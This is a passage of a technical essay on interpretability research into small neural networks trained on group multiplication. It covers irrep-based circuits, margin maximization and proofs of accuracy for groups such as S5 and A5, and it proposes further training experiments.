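The logit therefore depends only on $a^{-1}cb^{-1}$, which is the identity exactly when $c=ab$. Wu and colleagues call this property *bi-equivariance*. If $a$ is multiplied on the left, or $b$ on the right, by a group element, the logit stays the same when $c$ is multiplied by that element on the same side. The architecture does not enforce this property, and trained networks have it only approximately.

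The formula also suggests why the right answer has the highest logit. When $c=ab$, the factor $p^{\top}R(a^{-1}cb^{-1})p'$ is largest for $p=p'$, where the ReLU is zero, so the largest penalties disappear. For the five vectors of the standard irrep, the paper proves that the right answer has the highest logit for every choice of $q$. Another answer can tie with it if some of the five values are equal.

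The smallest sets for $S_5$ are:

| Irrep | Vectors | Order of the subgroup that fixes one vector | Neurons in a full circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| standard | 5 | 24 | 25 |
| first five-dimensional | 6 | 20 | 36 |
| standard times sign | 10 | 12 | 100 |
| second five-dimensional | 10 | 12 | 100 |
| six-dimensional | 20 | 6 | 400 |

The published table gives 12 vectors for the second five-dimensional irrep, but the subgroup it lists has order 12 and so has ten cosets. The sign irrep needs only two neurons. Their outputs add up to the desired product of signs plus an unwanted term that depends on $c$. The output bias removes this term, but the coset account leaves that bias out.

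Some of the regularities that Wu and colleagues report are the equality conditions of the margin theorem, while others go beyond it:

| Regularity in the trained ReLU networks | Required by the quadratic margin theorem? |
|---|---|
| the coefficient matrices have rank one | yes |
| $u$ and $v$ share the middle vector $q$ | yes |
| the output matrix is a positive multiple of the product of the input matrices | yes |
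| $p$ and $-r$ belong to one finite set that the group permutes | no |
| all neurons of an irrep have the same $q$ | no |
| all pairs of vectors contribute with equal strength | no |

The theorem requires three regularities in single neurons, and Wu and colleagues found all three for every group they examined whose irreps are real. This is good evidence that the optimal form stays the same when ReLUs replace squares. The last two regularities, which concern how neurons fit together, held in only about half of the networks for $S_5$.

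### What the sets correct in the earlier accounts

The sets provide details missing from both accounts. They specify which combinations of matrix entries a neuron uses, so that the ReLUs can perform the computation by comparing projections of $p$ and $p'$, and they relate the neurons to one another so that their errors cancel.

Belonging to one irrep and being constant on cosets are separate properties. The character of a faithful irrep has only the first, for example. The paper states that a function with both properties must have the form $x^{\top}R(g)\,y$, where $y$ belongs to a finite set of the kind above. This is true if the subgroup fixes only one direction in the irrep, but not in general. In the standard irrep of $S_5$, the permutations that leave both 4 and 5 in place fix a plane of vectors. The function

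$$b_1^{\top}R(g)\,b_4+b_2^{\top}R(g)\,b_5$$

lies in one irrep and is constant on the left cosets of that subgroup, but its coefficient matrix has rank two. The proof overlooks the possibility that the same irrep occurs more than once among the functions on the cosets. Here the margin argument supplies the missing condition, because a quadratic neuron that contained such a function could not be optimal.

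The Fields Institute talk abstract *Interpretation and Geometry of Representations of Group Operations in Neural Networks* also treats the conflicting circuits as versions of one algorithm, which it describes as an approximate Chinese remainder theorem. The Chinese remainder theorem shows how to recover a number from its remainders, and identifying a permutation from the cosets that contain it is a similar idea.

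### Why one middle vector?

The shared middle vector is harder to reconcile with margin maximization. In the 25-neuron network with values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, the closest wrong answer scores 2 less than the right one. We could split each neuron into smaller copies that assign the five values in different orders, without changing the total Euclidean norm. If all orders occur equally often, every misplaced number lowers the score by the same amount, and the gap doubles to 4. A wide ReLU network that maximized this margin would therefore not use the same $q$ in every neuron.

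Wu and colleagues suggest that a constant $q$ is one way to give all inputs the same margin, which a maximum-margin network must do. Networks in which $q$ varied had higher losses and larger weights in their data, which supports some advantage for a constant $q$. But the network with many orders also has equal margins, so this argument cannot be the whole explanation.

Weight decay may explain the rest, because it acts separately on the embedding and hidden matrices. For two matrices with a given product, the smallest possible sum of their squared entries is twice the sum of the product's singular values. The input weights of the standard neurons span four dimensions with one $q$ and sixteen with many, so at the same Euclidean norm the sum of singular values doubles, which cancels the gain in margin from using many. Once a sign circuit lowers the scores of the answers of opposite parity,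 the margin rises only from 4 to 6, and a single $q$ does better.

This is a conjecture based on idealized circuits, and it does not fit every network. For example, it does not fit the main $S_5$ network of Chughtai and colleagues, which has sixteen embedding dimensions for the standard irrep.

### Turning the explanation into a proof of accuracy

Wu and colleagues test their description by turning it into proofs of accuracy. Like the coset proofs in the previous section, these compare the margin of an idealized network with a bound on its distance from the real one. Here a program builds the idealized network from a proposed labelling, which assigns each neuron an irrep and its vectors, so that the network follows the circuit formulas exactly. Because of bi-equivariance, the idealized network has the same margin on every input, so the program needs to compute it for only one.

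A wrong labelling can weaken the bound but cannot make it false. The method is stricter than comparing weights with a theory, because every deviation from the theory weakens the guarantee. For a network with $m$ neurons, running all inputs takes on the order of $m|G|^3$ operations, while the proof takes on the order of $m|G|^2$.

The results for their 100 networks on $S_5$, each with 128 neurons, were:

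| Method | Mean guaranteed accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|
| run every input | 100% | 2.20 s |
| vector sets, all 100 networks | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| vector sets, the 55 networks that fit the description | 91.7% | |
| cosets alone | 0% | |

The bounds are near 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the others. The 55 networks that fit the description account for nearly all of the average, so the other 45 received almost no guarantee. The times exclude the search for a labelling, which relied on a fragile clustering step that the researchers repeated several times for each network.

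The networks that did not fit had one or both of two defects. In some, $q$ varied between neurons, although the different versions always lay in a plane. In others, the circuit lacked some pairs of vectors. Wu and colleagues speculate that these networks approximate the full sum, much as networks for modular addition approximate an integral. The defects occurred in 48% of the networks for $S_4$ and 78% of those for $A_5$. Missing pairs were more common in these groups. For $A_5$, doubling the width to 256 neurons and using weaker weight decay did not help noticeably.

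For every network that fit, replacing all the weights with their idealized versions lowered the loss, so the deviations from the circuit seem to be noise and not a hidden part of the computation. The method has not produced useful bounds on the loss itself.

In all 100 networks, including those without a guarantee, every neuron belonged to a single irrep and was constant on cosets. Why training selects coset neurons is therefore a broader question than whether the full circuit is present.

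### An experiment to separate the causes

The calculations above suggest that the ReLU favours coset neurons, but the trained networks also differ from the theorem's setting in having separate embedding and hidden matrices, and most are too narrow to hold the optimal network. Narrowness alone could matter, because the margin of a network with just one set of 25 neurons depends on the smallest gap between the five values under either activation. Even a quadratic network that narrow would therefore favour equal spacing.

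A clean test would be to train quadratic and ReLU networks on the full multiplication table, with $u$, $v$ and $w$ as direct parameters, the matching norm for each activation and very weak regularization. For every neuron, one would extract $p$, $q$ and $r$ from the coefficient matrices and measure how close $p$ and $r$ are to vectors fixed by a subgroup. Repeating the runs with narrower networks, and then with separate embedding matrices, would isolate the effects of width and embeddings.

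The result would be easy to interpret for $S_3$. In wide quadratic networks, the margin gives no reason for the angles of $p$ and $r$ to be unevenly spread, while in ReLU networks they should cluster at multiples of 60 degrees. If the quadratic networks showed the same clusters, the cause would have to be the training dynamics, not the margin. For $S_5$, part of the test needs no new training, because Morwani and colleagues have already trained quadratic networks on that group, and the vectors can be computed from their weights.

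## How closely trained networks match the predicted features

Trained networks agree well with the theorem's first claim, that each neuron belongs to a single irrep. The second claim, that every non-trivial irrep occurs, holds for wide quadratic networks trained on the whole table, but not for the narrower ReLU networks that most interpretability studies use. These two kinds of experiment differ in activation, norm, data, regularization, optimizer and width, and researchers have tested only some of these differences separately.

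### The runs designed to test the theorem

Morwani and colleagues trained quadratic networks on the full multiplication table with an $L_{2,3}$ penalty, and gave each network 1.6 to 1.8 times the width in the theorem:

| Task | Neurons | Width in the theorem | Training steps | Penalty coefficient | Final learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| addition mod 71 | 500 | 280 | 40,000 | $10^{-4}$ | 51.2 |
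| $S_3$ | 30 | 18 | 50,000 | $10^{-7}$ | 1,638.4 |
| $S_4$ | 200 | 126 | 50,000 | $10^{-7}$ | 1,638.4 |
| $S_5$ | 2,000 | 1,190 | 75,000 | $10^{-5}$ | 12.8 |

The first three runs used every input at every step, and the $S_5$ run used random batches of 1,000. In all four, the normalized margin approached the predicted maximum. (So did the margin of a 40-neuron network with a fourth-power activation, trained on the parity of four bits out of ten, for which they prove a similar theorem.)

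The test of the first claim measured how much of a weight vector's squared norm lay in its largest frequency or irrep. Before training, this share varied randomly among neurons. After training, it was almost exactly 1 for every neuron in the quadratic network for addition, and each neuron in the networks for symmetric groups had also concentrated in a single irrep.

The second claim also held. All 35 frequencies occurred in the network for addition, in roughly equal numbers. In the symmetric groups, higher-dimensional irreps had more neurons, as in the construction from the proof. But this last observation is weaker evidence than it looks, because a random start favours the same irreps. Here are three ways to divide a network for $S_5$:

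| Irrep of $S_5$ | Share of neurons in the construction | Share of cubed norm at the optimum | Share of the coordinates of a random weight vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| sign | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| each of dimension 4 | 10.8% | 12.1% | 13.4% |
| each of dimension 5 | 21.0% | 21.1% | 21.0% |
| dimension 6 | 36.3% | 33.3% | 30.3% |

If each neuron settled in an irrep with probability equal to that irrep's share of the coordinates, the neuron counts would be close to those in the construction. The optimum does determine the cubed norms, but even these differ clearly between the two explanations only for the sign irrep. A convincing test needs a group where the optimum and the starting weights favour different irreps.

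### A ReLU network with nearly pure frequencies

Morwani and colleagues also trained a 500-neuron ReLU network on addition modulo 71, with an ordinary $L_2$ penalty of $10^{-4}$. All the frequencies again occurred about equally often, but the neurons were less concentrated on a single frequency. The largest frequency typically accounted for about 90% of the squared norm of a neuron's embedding vector.

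Incomplete training could explain the other 10%, but so could the ReLU, because a pure cosine is not the best weight vector for a ReLU neuron. Suppose the residues are points on a continuous circle, $u$ and $v$ are the same cosine, and the output weights are the best ones for them under equal class weights. Subtracting from both $u$ and $v$ a cosine with three times the frequency and one fifth of the amplitude puts about 4% of the squared norm of the input weights at the new frequency. At equal norm, this raises the neuron's class-weighted margin by about 6%. The same change would lower a quadratic neuron's margin. Margin maximization with ReLUs would therefore produce some impurity, although this example accounts for less than half of the 10%.

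Non-commutative groups can behave differently. In the 100 ReLU networks for $S_5$ from the previous section, every neuron belongs to a single irrep by a fairly strict test. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) report in another version of that study, *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, that they assigned a neuron to an irrep only if the irrep explained more than 95% of the variance of the neuron's left input weights.

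Single-irrep neurons also appear where the margin theorem does not apply. In *Learning Words in Groups*, Shutman, Louidor and Tessler (2025) trained networks on plain multiplication and on products such as $aba^{-1}$. Most of their experiments used a squared loss and plain gradient descent without regularization, so the weak-regularization limit that leads to the maximum margin does not apply. For plain multiplication, the neurons still divided into sets, one for each irrep, and each set then evolved almost independently of the others. The claim that each neuron uses a single irrep is therefore correct as a description, but this does not show that margin maximization is the cause, because selection by the starting weights would produce the same result.

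### How many irreps the ReLU studies found

Chughtai and colleagues counted an irrep as used if the correlation between its character and the network's logits was above 0.005, a very low threshold. Their 50 ReLU networks for $S_5$ most often used two irreps, usually the sign and the standard irrep. None of the networks learned the six-dimensional irrep, which would have a third of the cubed norm in a maximum-margin quadratic network.

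The count also depends on when training stops. In one run, the network first learned the standard irrep and began to generalize. Around epoch 100,000, it also learned a five-dimensional irrep, and its test loss fell a second time.

Stander and colleagues sorted the neurons of their 128 networks for $S_5$ by subgroup, not by irrep. Every network had sign neurons and neurons for the subgroups that fix one number, so all 128 contained the sign and standard irreps. Most of the other subgroups are compatible with several irreps, so the sorting does not show how many networks came close to the full set of irreps.

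Wu and colleagues explain how often networks learn an irrep by the number of neurons in a full circuit. This explanation works well for the standard and six-dimensional irreps, but less well for those in between. A full circuit takes 36 neurons for one five-dimensional irrep and 100 for the other, yet Chughtai and colleagues describe the two as about equally common.

The groups where the margin argument predicts only some irreps would be more informative. Morwani and colleagues list no run on $A_5$ or $S_6$. Stander and colleagues trained 100 ReLU networks on $S_6$, each with 256 hidden neurons. Many of the neurons correspond to the subgroups that fix one number or to the exceptional copies of $S_5$, and such neurons belong to five-dimensional irreps. This fits the margin calculation, in which the five-dimensional irreps have 68% of the cubed norm. But a shortage of neurons would also favour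 two of these irreps, because they have sets of only six vectors.

The studies of $A_5$ also used ReLUs, while the calculation that excludes the five-dimensional irrep assumes quadratic activations. Wu and colleagues found icosahedral sets of vectors in networks trained on $A_5$. These sets belong to three-dimensional irreps, which the quadratic optimum contains, but finding them does not show that the five-dimensional irrep is missing from the networks.

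### Norm and activation

In a quadratic network, the ordinary $L_2$ norm could be the reason that irreps go missing. For example, a network for $S_5$ built from the smallest sets of optimal neurons described earlier needs 82 neurons if its logits are the standard character plus half the sign character, but 714 if it contains all six non-trivial irreps in balanced proportions.

| Norm | Margin with two irreps | Margin with six irreps |
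|---|---|---|
| $L_{2,3}$ | $1.03\times10^{-4}$ | $1.33\times10^{-4}$ |
| $L_2$ | $1.15\times10^{-5}$ | $0.50\times10^{-5}$ |

Under the $L_{2,3}$ norm, the network with the full set of irreps has a 28% larger margin than the two-irrep network. Under the $L_2$ norm, the two-irrep network has 2.3 times the margin of the full-set network, because dividing the norm among many neurons now reduces the margin. Ordinary weight decay would therefore favor quadratic networks that leave out most of the irreps.

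This explanation does not carry over to the ReLU networks. The $L_2$ norm matches the degree of a ReLU network, so splitting a neuron into smaller copies does not increase the penalty. The ReLU run on addition modulo 71 shows that a ReLU network with an $L_2$ penalty can keep every frequency. Combining ReLU with an $L_2$ penalty is therefore not enough to make irreps disappear, at least in a cyclic group. But Morwani and colleagues changed the activation and the norm at once, so their runs do not separate the effects of the two. The missing comparison is a quadratic network with an $L_2$ penalty.

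The networks of Chughtai and colleagues also differ in having separate embedding and hidden matrices. Chughtai and colleagues point out that this architecture favours low-rank matrices and may therefore lead networks to use few irreps. The sign and standard irreps together need an embedding of rank 17, while all six non-trivial irreps would need rank 119. Training the same ReLU network with $u$, $v$ and $w$ as direct parameters would test their suggestion.

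### Partial data

A network trained on part of the table only needs a margin on that part. Memorization uses a separate pair of neurons for each entry, so it needs fewer neurons when the training set is smaller. For $S_5$, the normalized margin of plain memorization is $2.7\times10^{-5}$ on the full table, and it grows in inverse proportion to the fraction of the table used for training. Plain memorization has a larger margin than the best full-table network when the training set is smaller than about 20% of the table. Chughtai, Stander and Wu and their colleagues all trained on 40%, where the irrep network still has twice the margin of plain memorization. A better memorization scheme could raise the 20% threshold, so this comparison does not prove that the optimum on 40% of the table consists of irreps.

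Partial data also removes the symmetry the proof depends on. With the full table, the terms $u(a)^2$ and $v(b)^2$ cancel on average between right and wrong answers, but with a random 40% of the entries they cancel only approximately. A neuron that mixes irreps could then gain a little by fitting chance patterns in the sample.

Shutman and colleagues tested this factor separately, but with squared loss instead of cross-entropy. They ran their experiments on full tables first and then on subsets, and report that the neurons still divided by irrep, which supports the first claim. The result is only weak evidence about which irreps survive under cross-entropy, because the squared-loss target includes every irrep. That target is 1 for the right answer and 0 for every wrong one, which equals $\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_R d_R\,\chi_R(abc^{-1})$. A network therefore needs every irrep to fit the whole table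 exactly, whatever their effect on the margin.

### Finite regularization

The theorem describes the limit as the penalty goes to zero, and networks trained on $S_5$ approach this limit surprisingly slowly as the penalty shrinks. Suppose the penalty is the stated coefficient times the cubed $L_{2,3}$ norm. Once training has settled, the network's probabilities for the wrong answers, rescaled to add up to 1, serve as the class weights in the proof. The remaining irreps must tie under those weights, because otherwise some would still be growing at the expense of others.

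For addition modulo 71, the required weights are equal, and wrong answers with equal logits have equal probabilities. The network can therefore reach the maximum normalized margin exactly, even at a coefficient of $10^{-4}$. For $S_3$ and $S_4$, the required weights are unequal, so the wrong answers cannot have exactly equal logits. At a coefficient of $10^{-7}$, the best networks reach about 98% of the maximum for $S_3$ and 95% for $S_4$.

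For $S_5$ the effect is large enough to remove the six-dimensional irrep. All six irreps tie only if an answer that is wrong by a double transposition is about 20 times as probable as one that is wrong by a 5-cycle, a difference of 3 in the logits. The six-dimensional irrep shifts this difference in the opposite direction, because its character is $-2$ on double transpositions and 1 on 5-cycles. A network that includes it can meet the condition only if the logit of the right answer is at least 12 above those of the double transpositions. This requires a coefficient below about $4\times10^{-8}$, but the $S_5$ run used $10^{-5}$. With that coefficient, the optimum contains no six-dimensional neurons, and its normalized margin is about 93% of the theoretical maximum.

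Yet Morwani and colleagues report that higher-dimensional irreps had more neurons in this run. Perhaps their penalty uses a different power of the norm, which would change the threshold. Alternatively, the six-dimensional neurons may still have been shrinking when training stopped. Under the optimal class weights, such a neuron is only about 4% worse than the others, so it shrinks slowly. By a rough estimate, it would still have about 30% of its norm at the end of the run, and a neuron count would treat it like any other neuron. Recording the cubed norm of each irrep during training would distinguish between the two explanations.

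### Optimizer

The choice of optimizer seems to matter less. Wu and colleagues used Adam, which rescales the step for each weight separately, with a weight decay of $2\times10^{-4}$. Chughtai and colleagues used AdamW, a variant that applies weight decay outside this rescaling, with a weight decay of 1. Wu and colleagues tried both and noticed no significant difference in the final networks, but Adam reached a general solution in about a tenth of the epochs. Runs by Morwani and colleagues and by Shutman and colleagues also produced single-irrep neurons with plain gradient descent.

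These comparisons do not show whether Adam changes the number of irreps in a wide network. Both optimizers that Wu and colleagues compared rescale the steps, and their networks had only 128 neurons.

### Width

Chughtai and colleagues repeated the $S_5$ experiment at widths from 32 to 256 hidden neurons and saw no noticeable effect on which irreps the networks learned. Smaller networks often failed to generalize, and some that did generalize replaced the sign irrep with a higher-dimensional one late in training.

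That last detail suggests that irreps do compete for neurons. The absence of a wider effect is not strong evidence against this, because even the widest networks in the experiment, with 256 neurons, were too narrow to contain all the irreps. The margin theorem for $S_5$ assumes 1,190 neurons, and the smaller construction needs 714. The circuits that Wu and colleagues describe for ReLU networks would need 663, including 400 for the six-dimensional irrep alone. Repeating the experiment with 1,000 or 2,000 neurons would be simple, and I think it is the most promising extension, because width is the clearest difference between the ReLU networks that dropped irreps and the one for addition that kept every frequency.

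Shutman and colleagues connect the required width to the number of multiplications needed to multiply two matrices, a classical problem in algebra. They study a simplified network in which a hidden neuron outputs the product $u(a)v(b)$ instead of a square. Such a network with $m$ neurons can represent a three-way table if and only if the table is a sum of $m$ products $u(a)v(b)w(c)$. The smallest possible $m$ is the table's *tensor rank*. For group multiplication, the table splits into one matrix multiplication for each irrep. Strassen's algorithm multiplies $2\times2$ matrices using seven products instead of the obvious eight. In the small dimensions they could check, Shutman and colleagues found that trained networks often succeeded with as few neurons as their bounds allow.

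A network that uses fewer neurons in this way has a smaller margin. Strassen's first product multiplies the sum of the diagonal entries of one matrix by the corresponding sum for the other. In the standard irrep of $S_3$, the neuron for this product has weight vectors that are multiples of the character, and it reaches only 71% of the largest margin possible for its norm. A network near the minimum width can therefore have single-irrep neurons and perfect accuracy without the rank-one form that maximizes the margin. A fair test of the theorem requires a network with more neurons than it needs to solve the task.

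### A quadratic network on $A_5$

A training run on the group $A_5$, similar to those of Morwani and colleagues, would best separate the margin account from its rivals. The five-dimensional irrep has no weight at the maximum-margin optimum, but at the start of training it has 25 of the 59 non-trivial coordinates of each weight vector, more than any other irrep. If the starting weights determine which features the network learns, many neurons should settle on this irrep and stay there. $S_6$ would offer a larger difference in margin, but its multiplication table has 518,400 entries, 144 times as many as the 3,600 of $A_5$.

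The experiment should train a quadratic network, with $u$, $v$ and $w$ as direct parameters, on the full multiplication table using cross-entropy loss and an $L_{2,3}$ penalty. The construction from the proof needs 486 neurons for all four non-trivial irreps, so a width of about 800 would leave the same room to spare as in the earlier runs. The experiment should use many seeds and record the normalized margin and the cubed norm of each irrep throughout training.

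Unlike $S_5$, this group does not require an extremely small penalty. The four irreps tie only if the double transpositions have a negative weight, and a network's probabilities are never negative. As long as the logits depend only on the conjugacy class of the error, a network with rank-one neurons in all four irreps cannot be at rest at any strength of regularization. At least one irrep has to shrink away, and the margin shows whether it was the right one:

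| Irreps that remain | Largest possible normalized margin |
|---|---|
| both of dimension 3, and dimension 4 | $4.32\times10^{-4}$ |
| one of dimension 3, and dimensions 4 and 5 | $4.00\times10^{-4}$ |
| both of dimension 3 only | $3.98\times10^{-4}$ |
| dimensions 4 and 5 only | $3.66\times10^{-4}$ |

The margin account predicts the first row. If most seeds ended in the other rows, training would be stopping at local optima, and the starting weights would be the better guide to which irreps survive. A run's margin might pass close to $4.17\times10^{-4}$, the value for the balanced network with all four irreps, but it should not stay there.

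Training must run for a long time to reach the predicted features. Near the optimum, a neuron in the five-dimensional irrep is only 7% worse than the others, and only this difference makes it shrink. With the penalty and final learning rate of the $S_3$ and $S_4$ runs, the neuron would take roughly 40,000 steps to shrink to a sixth of its norm. A run that stopped early could easily seem to contradict the theorem.

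A second set of runs, identical except for a squared loss and no penalty, would serve as a control. These networks can't fit the table exactly without the five-dimensional irrep, so they should keep it. If networks with the same starting weights lost the irrep under cross-entropy but kept it under the squared loss, neither the group nor the initialization could explain the difference.
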